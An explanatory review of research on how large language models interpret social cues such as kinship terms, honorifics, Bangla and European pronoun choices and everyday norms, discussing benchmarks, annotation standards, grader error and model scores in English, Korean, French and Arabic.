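# How well large language models read social cues across cultures and relationships

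## What a social cue is and what a model has to infer from it

Large language models are computer systems trained on very large amounts of text. People now ask them what a colleague's message meant, how to address a friend's grandmother, or whether to accept a host's offer in an unfamiliar country. A useful answer depends on social cues, which are anything in words, tone or setting that people use to work out their relationship to each other or what others expect of them. Interpreting these cues takes social commonsense, the everyday knowledge that people use, mostly without noticing, to understand others and behave acceptably.

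Suppose one person says "You never listen to me" and the other answers "Sorry, what?" Between friends, this exchange is a joke. Between partners, the same answer could turn a complaint into a quarrel. Between coworkers, the first remark may be about an ignored warning, and in many offices a junior employee would not say it to a manager. *Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the remark to show why a single correct label for a relationship is often hard to justify, because the words fit a serious grievance and playful banter equally well. A reader can tell which is meant only from the wider conversation and the language in use. To follow the exchange, the reader has to infer how close the speakers are, whether one has authority over the other, whether the complaint is real, and what sort of reply would be acceptable.

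### Four inferences

It helps to keep four inferences apart, because a model can get one right and another wrong in the same reply.

One thing a model has to infer from a social cue is how the speakers are related. Suppose a young Korean man greets an older woman as *eomeoni*, literally "mother". She may be his mother, but Korean speakers also use the word for a friend's mother or an older woman outside the family, so the model needs the rest of the conversation to tell which meaning applies.

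A model may also have to infer which form of address suits the listener. Bangla has three words for "you". *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes *apni* as the form for elders, authority figures and strangers, *tumi* as the form for peers or, politely, for someone junior, and *tui* as the form for close friends, siblings and children. The wrong choice can sound rude even if the rest of the sentence is correct. If an English speaker asks a model to translate "Can you help me?" into Bangla, the request doesn't indicate which form to use.

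A model also has to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) gives the example of two people who have just had dinner together. One asks in Mandarin, leaving out the subject, something like "Have chewing gum?" The listener understands that the speaker is asking whether she has gum and would like a piece. The gap between words and meaning is wider in ritual politeness, such as the Persian system of *taarof*, where people make conventional offers, refusals and compliments that both sides know are not meant literally.

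Finally, a model has to infer which behaviour is acceptable in the situation. This depends on social norms, which are shared and usually unwritten expectations about how acceptable a behaviour is in a given situation. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings by 555 Americans of everyday acts in everyday places, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading averaged 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. A model that had learned only that reading is acceptable could not predict these differences.

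### Describing how two people stand to each other

A relationship can be described by a category, such as "friends" or "coworkers", or by where it falls on three relational dimensions: hierarchy (who ranks above whom), intimacy (how close the two people are) and formality (how official or careful their manner is). Kim and colleagues had people rate dialogues from American and Korean films on a five-point scale for each dimension. The hierarchy scale ran from one speaker ranking far above the other, through equality, to the reverse.

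The scales have older roots in psychology. *Are friends electric?*, an article on human-robot relationships, summarises work by Wish and colleagues, who analysed ratings of twenty-five typical role relations and found four underlying dimensions: equal or unequal, intense or superficial, informal or formal, and friendly or hostile. Hierarchy, intimacy and formality closely match the first three, but no scale covers friendliness. This omission matters because two allies and two rivals can get the same scores on all three scales.

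Even so, the scales can show differences that the categories miss. People expect friends to be close, equal and informal with each other, yet more than 40% of the friendships in Kim and colleagues' material do not fit that description. Parents and children usually do not sound like equals, but a parent can talk to a teenager the way a classmate would, so a reader cannot rule out that relationship just because two speakers sound like equals.

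Much of the evidence about rank and closeness comes from what people call each other. A term of address is a word for the person being spoken to, such as "Officer" in "Hi, Officer". A term of reference is a word for someone being spoken about, such as "my Dad" in "that's my Dad". A man who says both in one conversation is talking to a police officer about his father, but anyone who confuses the two kinds of term would conclude that the officer is his father.

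English keeps the two fairly distinct. Korean often does not: a teacher may tell a pupil "the teacher told you to do this", meaning "I told you". Vietnamese goes further, and speakers use kinship nouns such as *anh* ("elder brother") and *ông* ("grandfather") for "I", "you" or "he", depending on the situation. Korean adults also commonly avoid each other's first names and may call a neighbour "Minsu's Dad", after his child.

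Honorifics are words or grammatical forms that mark respect or rank. In Korean, many of them are verb forms, so a speaker can say the soup is hot with or without honouring the listener, and the statement about the soup stays the same. Their absence is also informative. If two Koreans discuss work without honorifics and one tells the other what to do, an English reader may take them for a boss and a subordinate, but a Korean reader would normally rule that out because a subordinate would have used honorifics.

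### Familiar and polite pronouns

Bangla speakers choose among pronouns much as French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous* and German speakers between *du* and *Sie*, but Bangla has more options. The classic account of this kind of choice is Brown and Gilman's *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), which uses T for the familiar pronoun and V for the polite one, after Latin *tu* and *vos*, and explains the choice between them by two relations, power and solidarity.

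Power, in their sense, is the degree to which one person can control another's behaviour. Two people cannot both have power over each other in the same area of life. When pronouns follow power, the superior says T and receives V, as medieval nobles did with commoners and parents did with their children. Solidarity is a shared likeness, such as having the same family, school or profession. When pronouns follow solidarity, both people use the same one, T if they share enough and V if they do not.

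The two rules conflict for some pairs. A father is a superior, which calls for V, and close family, which calls for T. A waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant is traditionally an inferior, which calls for T, and a stranger, which calls for V. Well into the nineteenth century, people followed the power rule in such cases, so fathers received V and waiters T. By the late 1950s, they mostly followed the solidarity rule. When Brown and Gilman asked students about six pairs of this kind, only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian still followed the one-way pattern. Power still mattered when two people moved to mutual T, because the suggestion came more gracefully from the elder or the employer. Mutual T was also spreading to people who shared a task or a danger, and several French informants reported that mountaineers switch to it above a certain altitude.

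Those percentages came from a narrow sample of 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all of them students visiting Boston who came from upper-middle-class families in large cities. The two relations have held up better than the percentages, but they do not determine the rules of any one language. Helmbrecht notes in *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, that a French son-in-law keeps saying *vous* to his mother-in-law, where a German says *du*. Russians can switch from the familiar form back to the polite one mid-conversation for effect, but Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot switch back.

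Of the 207 languages in Helmbrecht's sample, 136 make no politeness distinction in "you", 49 have two levels and 15 have more. In the other seven, speakers largely avoid polite "you" and use titles or kinship words instead. English speakers make a similar distinction with names. *Address in American English* found that people tended to address someone at least fifteen years older by title and last name, and to be called by their first name in return. It also found that two Americans could move from mutual titles to mutual first names after as little as five minutes of conversation.

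### High-context communication, and why it fits messages better than countries

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished messages by how much they leave unsaid. In a high-context message, most of the information is already in the people or the setting, while in a low-context message the words carry nearly all of it. In *Understanding Cultural Differences*, Hall and Hall illustrate high context with twins who grew up together and low context with two lawyers in a courtroom. They also describe an American boss who normally uses an assistant's familiar name and one day switches to the formal one. The assistant knows at once that something is wrong, though the boss has not mentioned it.

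Hall's idea is useful when applied to a message, because it directs attention to what an outside reader is missing. Hall also applied it to whole peoples, placing Japanese, Arabs and Mediterranean peoples on the high side and Americans, Germans and Scandinavians on the low side. Oliver (2016), in *From Class to Culture*, criticizes this use for treating each nation as uniform and giving no real place to class, region, ethnicity or gender. The British sociolinguist Basil Bernstein had drawn almost the same contrast before Hall and tied it to social class. Hall's own examples include Japanese speakers who become pointedly explicit when they want to. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed the research that uses the country rankings and judged the rankings "flawed or, at best, very limited". A model that discounts a polite "yes" merely because the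 writer is Japanese is therefore relying on weak evidence.

Work on language models still uses the label. Sijan and colleagues call Bangla a high-context language because everyday Bangla encodes social relationships. This is slightly odd by Hall's definition, since a pronoun that marks rank puts the information into the words. The difficulty depends on the task, because the Bangla word for "you" gives a reader more information than the English one but also requires a writer to know more about the relationship before choosing it.

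### How a model picks up social regularities from text

A language model has to infer these rules from text, because nobody gives it a list. In the main stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Letters that open with "Dear Professor" rarely close with "love and kisses", and a model has to learn that pattern to predict closings well, along with many others about who writes to whom and how.

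The patterns in the training text are there because the people who wrote it were following norms. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper in social theory, describes training as statistically registering language that norms have already shaped, and distinguishes this from acquiring the norms. Developers usually then have people compare answers and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. These comparisons provide some evidence of what readers find acceptable, which raw text lacks.

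Strimling and colleagues queried GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and found that its estimates were closer to the average American rating than any individual participant's ratings were. They attribute this to learning from language alone, which is a little too strong if the model was later tuned on human preferences, as is now routine.

Among its errors, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the model interpreted "reading" as a solitary activity during the service, while Americans thought of hymns and scripture. The model rated kissing at the movies at 7.41, while people rated it at 4.57, perhaps because films and novels show the couple far more often than the people they annoy. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers could not inspect the model's workings.

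Other cues never reach the page. A transcript of "You never listen to me" leaves out the laugh or the slammed door, and it leaves out the ten years in which one of the two really did not listen. Cheng and Cotterell put a number on this kind of loss. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else, including who is speaking and what came before. Then

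H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side of the equation is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even with the context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is small because people mostly understand each other. The last term is the uncertainty that the context removes. From this they derive an upper limit on how often any system can recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone. More training text cannot raise the limit, and it falls as speakers leave more to context.

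They checked the result on about 905,000 short lines of Mandarin television subtitles, a fifth of which drop the pronoun. They estimated that the highest possible accuracy in naming the right pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" reached 85%. Six models released between 2023 and 2025, including Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B, did little better than the rule. Larger models might come closer to 93%.

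The ceiling applies only to an utterance on its own, but an assistant often gets more. A user can paste in the whole thread and add that the sender is a manager who has been joking all week. The model then has a description of the tone and history. If it still misreads the message, missing context is a less convincing explanation.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

When a model is asked which Bangla pronoun suits an elder, the question points to the rule. In conversation, the model has to notice unprompted that there is a choice to make and work out from the setting who is older or senior. It must weigh the rules when they conflict, as they may with a young doctor and an elderly patient, and then use the same form throughout its reply. Sijan and colleagues built their test around this difference. Their Bangla scenarios specify the people, the place and the purpose of the talk, and leave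 the model to choose the form of address. Many earlier tests of cultural competence asked for facts about history, literature or geography, which a model can recall without having to address anyone properly. A wrong pronoun is harder to notice in a fluent reply because the sentence is still grammatical.

The same caution applies to the American ratings. Strimling and colleagues told GPT-4.5 which behaviour, place and country to consider, and asked it for a numerical rating. They distinguish this skill from human-like social understanding. When a user pastes in a funeral speech and asks only for a grammar check, the model has to recognise without being asked that the joke in the second paragraph might hurt the widow.

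## Deciding what counts as a correct reading

A model's score for reading social cues is the share of its answers that match a standard researchers have to choose. The choice is easy for some cues. Few Bangla speakers, for example, would accept *tui*, the most familiar form of "you", for a stranger's grandmother. Choosing a standard is hard for a remark like "You never listen to me", and *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) identifies the lack of a checkable right answer as the main obstacle to testing everyday social reasoning. Researchers mostly use one of four substitutes: a rule from an etiquette guide, the majority view of annotators (people who label the test items), a set of acceptable answers ranked by likelihood, or the average of a large survey.

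### Four standards

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) relied on the Cultural Atlas, an etiquette guide that several Australian organisations produce to teach Australians about other cultures. GPT-4 Turbo turned the guide's rules for 75 countries into 2,633 short stories, each with a question about whether a character behaved acceptably. In one, a guest in Egypt clears his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The expected answer is "no", because the guide recommends leaving a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation.

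A guide works well for rules that people can state and mostly agree on. It also covers countries where a researcher could not easily recruit annotators. But it gives one rule for Egyptians of every age, region and class. Rao and colleagues had people from the United States, Mexico and India check a sample of the stories. These checkers could confirm that a story fitted the guide's rule, but not that Egyptians follow it.

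*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of Persian ritual politeness. The expected replies came from 15 academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed them. When 11 other native speakers answered a selection of the scenarios, their replies met the expectation 81.8% of the time where *taarof* was called for, so a model with a perfect score would follow the references more closely than those speakers did. Some of the speakers' misses may be slips, and others may mean that the written rule is too strict.

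A majority vote among native annotators is a better standard for cues that ordinary speakers recognise at once, such as whether a Korean sentence sounds respectful. It reflects how people talk now. However, a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to nil. If the two dissenters are older or come from another region, a model that gives their answer scores zero, the same as a model that gives a nonsensical one.

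Accepting several answers avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues sort the possible relationships in each film dialogue into highly likely, less likely and unlikely, which suits dialogues that support more than one reading. They pool the answers of three annotators, so a relationship can count as highly likely when only one of them named it. The annotators' lists overlapped little, with any two sharing on average 27% of the labels either gave for an English dialogue and 34% for a Korean one. For unlikely relationships the figures were 84% and 69%, partly because annotators picked those from a fixed list and wrote the likely ones in their own words. Annotators therefore agreed more on the labels used to judge a model's answer "unlikely" than on those used to judge it "highly likely".

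Survey averages suit questions of degree, such as how acceptable it is to read in church, and individual quirks largely cancel out with enough respondents. But an average doesn't show how much respondents disagree, and it can be a rating that nobody gave. If half a country rates an act at 1 and the other half at 8, the average is 4.5.

### One answer under three rules

An invented example shows how much the definition of a correct reading matters. Two people in a dialogue tease each other about a forgotten birthday, and one offers to bring the other soup. Three annotators each write down the relationship they find most likely and one other that would also fit. Anna and Ben both put "siblings" first and add "friends". Chloe puts "friends" first and adds "dating".

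Suppose a model answers "friends". Under a single-label rule, one annotator writes the answer key, so the model is right if that annotator is Chloe and wrong if it is Anna or Ben. Under a majority rule, the model is wrong because "siblings" has two first choices to one. Under a several-answers rule that accepts any answer the annotators wrote, the model is right.

| Model's answer | Single label (Chloe's) | Majority of first choices | Several answers, pooled |
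|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Siblings | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Dating | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Boss and employee | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The majority rule rejects "friends", even though it is the only answer that all three annotators accepted. The pooled rule is too lenient, since it gives "dating" as much credit as "friends" although only Chloe thought of it. Researchers could instead give each answer credit in proportion to the number of annotators who named it. "Friends" would then earn full credit, "siblings" two thirds and "dating" one third.

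### SocialIQa, ToMi and FauxPas-EAI

Three widely used older tests allow one right answer per question. For one of them, *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write about 38,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday situations. In one question, Alex spills the food she has just prepared all over the floor, and the model must say whether she will want to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. Five workers voted on each question meant for testing, and the researchers discarded any without a majority, which removed some of the most ambiguous cases. New workers then chose the official answer 87% of the time on a sample of the development set, which other researchers usually test on.

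ToMi tests whether a model can keep track of what each character believes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Nickel, Le and Boureau, 2019) introduced it after showing that models could pass earlier tests by exploiting regularities in the data. A program generates the stories, which are modeled on a well-known test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a closet, and the model is asked where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved.

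*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) adapts a clinical test for children into FauxPas-EAI, a test for models. In a typical faux pas, a guest tells the hosts that she likes every cake except apple pie, unaware that they have baked one for her. After each story, the model must say whether anyone said something they should not have, identify the remark, answer a comprehension question, and say whether the speaker knew the awkward fact. A story counts as solved only if all four answers are right. In the clinical version, children aged 9 to 11 solved an average of 8.2 out of 10 faux pas stories.

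Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, audited all three tests. Two researchers, supervised by a senior colleague, read every item the study used. They found flaws in 576 of 1,954 questions (29.5%) in SocialIQa's development set. Of these, 361 had problems of meaning, such as ambiguous wording or an action assigned to the wrong person. Another 130 had implausible or socially odd content, and 85 had formal defects such as duplicated answers or broken grammar.

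They also generated 100 ToMi stories with 600 questions. The official answer contradicted the story in 50 questions, and the program misclassified the type of belief in 126 and mixed up the characters' roles in 270. Four of the 44 FauxPas-EAI stories were faulty, for example because a question required guessing whether a teacher knew a pupil's parent.

Earlier studies also found that people sometimes disagree with a benchmark's official answers. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMi often leaves a container's location unclear, so whether people's answers match the official ones depends on the object in the story. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), people rated the plausibility of each answer to 125 SocialIQa questions. The official answers averaged 3.86 and the top-rated answers 3.98,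 so the official answer was usually but not always the most plausible.

Scoring added further errors. ToMi's usual scoring requires the exact expected word, and about 30% of the answers marked wrong were true but less specific, such as naming the room instead of the box inside it. For FauxPas-EAI, researchers counted the character differences between a model's answer and the official one, so a correct paraphrase could fail and a wrong answer in similar words could pass. In both tests, researchers also asked the model each question separately, while people see all the questions about a story together.

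Mousavi and colleagues ran five models released between 2020 and 2024 on the original and the cleaned items. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on both sets.

| Model | SocialIQa | ToMi | FauxPas-EAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56 → 63 | 47 → 69 | 60 → 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 → 80 | 67 → 73 | 75 → 75 |
| GPT-4 | 81 → 90 | 70 → 85 | 82 → 84 |
| o1-preview | 80 → 92 | 76 → 86 | 70 → 71 |
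| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71 → 79 | 68 → 81 | 61 → 60 |

The models had not changed, so part of each low score on SocialIQa and ToMi came from faults in the test. The ranking also changed on SocialIQa, where GPT-4 beat o1-preview by one point on the original version and lost by two on the cleaned one. The ToMi gains come from both corrected answers and more lenient scoring, and the table does not separate their effects. All five models are now old, but the same faulty items would also distort a new model's score.

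The audit describes o1-preview's 92% as better than human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% comes from the uncleaned questions, and people would presumably do better on the cleaned ones too. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each cleaned SocialIQa question five times. Scores varied considerably, and the researchers attribute this to the models' reliance on surface wording. They checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so some of the variation may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

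Even a flawless item of this kind gives the model a neutral account of the whole situation, but an assistant usually hears about a quarrel from one of the people in it. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* compares the two conditions and finds that models do consistently worse when a user tells them about the same events.

### When people disagree about common sense

Cleaning cannot help when a question is clear but people answer it differently. *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) therefore uses no official answers. It uses ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, mostly US residents. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement. Of the 21 who saw "Eighty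 percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed.

The researchers put the same two questions to 34 models and scored models and people alike. A consensus score is the share of statements on which the respondent's own answer matches the majority. An awareness score is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority. The final score, which they call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

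commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A respondent with 81% for consensus and 64% for awareness would get 72%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the human participants. Of the 34 models, 24 scored below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third of the participants. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

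This method still relies on majorities. The 12-to-9 vote about showing up counts as much as a unanimous one, and two people changing their minds would reverse it. The statements also include aphorisms and lines from campaign emails, and a third of them describe the physical world, so the score measures more than social common sense.

A second analysis tests directly whether models can tell which statements divide people. Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, and scored each statement by how widely that population shared it. They scored the statements the same way for the human participants. When they split the participants at random into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that shortfall is due to chance, because each half had only about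 a dozen ratings per statement. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so a statement that divides Americans evenly can be scored as if nearly everyone agreed on it.

### Using one model to grade another

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a free-text reply to a taxi driver's offer of a free ride is harder. Because human marking is slow and expensive, researchers often give a second model the reply and the expected behaviour and ask whether they match. The second model then only has to check the reply against a norm it has been given. This can work better than comparing strings. On FauxPas-EAI, Mousavi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades agreed with human ones at 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a string comparison based on character counts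 scored 0.77. They still recommend using a model grader only as an aid to human evaluation.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that their grader, GPT-4, agreed with people on 94% of the 50 replies they checked. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Kim and colleagues report 92% agreement for their grader, GPT-4o, the average of 97.85% in English and 86.2% in Korean. GPT-4o made about six times as many mistakes in Korean, so part of any gap between a model's English and Korean scores could come from the grading.

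Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out what such mistakes do to a score. Let θ be the true share of correct replies, q₁ the share of correct replies that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of incorrect replies that it fails. The score to expect is then

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If the grader is right 92% of the time on both correct and incorrect replies, a model's expected score is p = 0.84θ + 0.08, where θ is the share of its replies that are actually correct. A model that is correct 80% of the time scores 75.2%, and one that is correct 77% of the time scores 72.7%, so a gap of 3 points shrinks to about 2.5. With a grader that is right 94% of the time, it shrinks to about 2.6.

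That loss is modest, but the estimate assumes that the grader treats both models alike. Two models could each be correct 75% of the time while the grader misjudges 6% of each one's replies. If every error passes a fluent but wrong reply from the first model or fails a blunt but correct reply from the second, the models score 81% and 69%, a gap of 12 points. Real errors are rarely so one-sided, but a quarter of that imbalance would still create a 3-point gap. On TaarofBench, the top two models scored 56.2% and 54.8% overall, a difference of about six scenarios out of 450. A 6% error rate means about 27 wrong grades for each model, so the test cannot establish which is better.

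Researchers can correct for a grader's errors by solving the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Researchers first need people to grade a sample of the same replies to estimate q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader passes 90% of correct replies and fails 70% of incorrect ones, and the raw score is 30%, researchers need about 200 human-graded replies to get an uncertainty range less than 10 points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction can create a false difference between two models if researchers use the same pair of error rates for both when the grader's actual error rates differ. The division magnifies any mismatch, especially when the grader is poor. Anyone comparing two models in English and Korean would therefore need people to grade a sample of each model's replies in each language.

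## Testing whether a model can tell how two speakers are related

People often paste a conversation into an assistant without saying who is in it, so the assistant has to work out from the words whether the speakers are friends, relatives or a clerk and a customer. Kim and colleagues built SCRIPTS to test this skill. Their annotators rated film dialogues from SCRIPTS for hierarchy, intimacy and formality.

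### A test built from film scenes

SCRIPTS contains 1,147 short dialogues from 60 films: 580 in English from 28 American films and 567 in Korean from 32 Korean films. Kim and colleagues chose films from 2000 or later and left out medieval fantasy and stories about aliens. They replaced the characters' names with letters so that a model could not easily recognise the film or guess a speaker's gender. The average dialogue has ten turns. A third person takes part in 42% of the dialogues, so the model must say how two particular speakers are related without confusing either of them with the third.

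Three students with at least ten years' experience of the language and culture annotated each dialogue. Each could name up to five highly likely relationships in their own words, and a relationship counts as highly likely if any annotator named it. A relationship counts as unlikely if it is on a list of 27 common relationships and at least two annotators ruled it out. The remaining relationships on the list count as less likely. The average dialogue has between three and four highly likely relationships and about 21 unlikely ones.

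Annotators gave open answers, so they could name relationships that a fixed list would miss. They judged 230 different relationships highly likely in English and 617 in Korean, including shaman and client, and older brother and sister-in-law. The researchers then discarded 13% of the dialogues because the three annotators' best answers had nothing in common. This removed careless labels, but also scenes that careful readers understand differently, so the test is probably easier than an unfiltered one would be.

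Some earlier datasets avoided most of this work by giving two characters one label for the whole film, such as "mother and son". Kim and colleagues compared such labels with their annotators' judgements and found that 19% did not fit the scene. A couple who marry at the end of a film may be strangers when they first speak, and two sisters who run a shop may sound like coworkers when they discuss a late delivery. If a model answered "strangers" or "coworkers" for these scenes, the film-level label would make the answer wrong even though it fits the scene.

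### Scores in English and Korean

Each model received the dialogue and a list of example relationships, and could answer with one of the examples or in its own words. Kim and colleagues ran every model five times on each dialogue and kept its most frequent answer. GPT-4o then graded that answer against the annotators' labels. The table gives the percentage of dialogues for which each model named a highly likely or an unlikely relationship. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

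| Model | English, highly likely | English, unlikely | Korean, highly likely | Korean, unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.4 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 8.4 | 78.3 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 10.9 | 69.3 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.2 | 22.8 | 55.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Kanana-2-30B | 55.6 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 39.2 |
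| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5 | 15.4 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 52.2 |

In English, GPT-5 was no better at finding a highly likely relationship than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Korean, it was almost ten points better, and so did equally well in both languages on this measure. The larger Qwen3 model also beat the smaller one by 13 points in Korean but did not beat it in English.

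Models that Korean companies had trained with a particular focus on Korean had no clear advantage. The best of three such models, A.X-4.0-Light, named a highly likely relationship for 46.7% of the Korean dialogues, about four percentage points more than Qwen3-8B. Kanana-1.5-8B did so for 32.8%, hardly more than the smaller Llama model. Exaone 4.0 scored higher in Korean (40.9%) than in English (31.8%), but far below GPT-4o in both.

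Every model in the table named unlikely relationships more often in Korean than in English, and GPT-5 did so three times as often. Part of this gap may come from the test. Annotators marked 23 relationships as unlikely in the average Korean dialogue and 18.5 in the average English one. A model that picked at random from the examples would name an unlikely one more than 80% of the time in Korean and about 69% of the time in English. Eight of the Korean films are also thrillers, compared with two of the American ones.

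Grading also makes the comparison between languages less certain, because GPT-4o makes more mistakes when grading Korean answers. The Korean percentages for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 add up to more than 100, so some answers must count as both highly likely and unlikely. The highly likely rates are safer for comparing the languages, because annotators supplied about the same number of highly likely labels per dialogue in each.

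### Four kinds of misreading

Kim and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, then read the reasoning to find out why the models gave the unlikely answers. Reasoning this way did not reliably raise the models' scores. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, several models made the same mistakes on the same scenes.

In one English scene, a police officer is looking for an elderly man missing from a nursing home. The other speaker greets the officer as "Officer" and explains that the old man is "my Dad", who has been unable to talk since a stroke. Llama, Gemini and GPT models all answered that the two speakers were parent and child. They treated "my Dad", a term of reference, as a term of address and did not account for "Officer". The speaker also calls the old man "Pop", a real term of address for a father, which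 makes the scene slightly harder. This kind of mistake was more common in Korean, where speakers often use such terms for themselves.

In one Korean scene, GPT-4o noticed the right cues but weighed them badly. Two colleagues discuss a dead body and whether the person drowned, and one tells the other to take a closer look. GPT-4o noted that they spoke casually without honorifics, that they were discussing work, and that one did as the other said. It gave the most weight to the last point and answered "supervisor and subordinate". The annotators chose "friends" or "coworkers", which fits the lack of honorifics.

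Models also struggled with relationships that depart from the usual pattern. In another English scene, a boy mentions that his father will be seeing "Mom" at "my parent-teacher thing", then confesses that he loves a girl who wants someone else. All three annotators recognised a parent and child, but the models answered "siblings". GPT-4o found the conversation "more peer-like rather than hierarchical or guiding". Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that the father was a bachelor and that the boy's parents were dead, but the printed dialogue supports neither claim. The models gave more weight to the casual tone than to the parent-teacher meeting, which is strong evidence that one speaker is a parent.

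The remaining errors involve words and forms specific to Korean. Models often answered "parent and child" whenever *eomeoni* ("mother") appeared, though the word doesn't always refer to the speaker's own mother. A Qwen model mistook *hyungsoo* (an older brother's wife) for an older brother, and *hyungnim* (a respectful word for an older brother or senior man) for a father. Models also misread honorifics, mistaking friends for a superior and subordinate, and vice versa.

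Kim and colleagues sorted 30 of GPT-4o's failures in each language by hand. In English, the largest group (36.7%) came from failing to combine several cues. In Korean, 46% came from features specific to the language or culture. With so few cases, either share could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The groups also overlap, because the scene with the body illustrates a failure to combine cues, but a reader needs to know how Korean honorifics work to get it right.

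A misread relationship can lead to bad advice. In a Korean scene at a shoe shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified a clerk and a customer as mother and child. The researchers then asked whether one of them should give the other their home address. The model responded that this was fine because children naturally tell their mothers where they live.

### Who has power over whom

A label such as "father and son" does not show who has more power in a particular conversation. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Shape of Power*, examined this in 100 scenes from films about everyday life, 38 in French and 62 in Egyptian Arabic. Two native speakers of each language labelled more than 20 features of every scene, including the speakers' relationship, any difference in power or social status between them, and personal details such as religion.

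The table shows how well the two annotators agreed with each other and how well two models, working from text, agreed with the annotators. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judgement | French: people | French: Gemini 3.1 Pro | French: GPT-5.1 | Arabic: people | Arabic: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Arabic: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of relationship | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
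| Whether they know each other | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Difference in power | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Difference in social status | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Religion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the annotators on the type of relationship almost as well as they agreed with each other. That looks better than the SCRIPTS results, but the models had more information. Along with the dialogue, they received summaries of the scene and of the film so far, with descriptions of the characters, and such summaries can reveal a relationship.

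Differences in power were harder for both people and models to judge. Agreement between two native speakers was only 0.44, so a model that disagreed with one of them had not necessarily misread the scene. Still, both models fell well short of the human level in both languages. The SCRIPTS annotators had similar trouble with hierarchy, with agreement of 0.33 in English and 0.46 in Korean, where honorifics may make rank easier to see.

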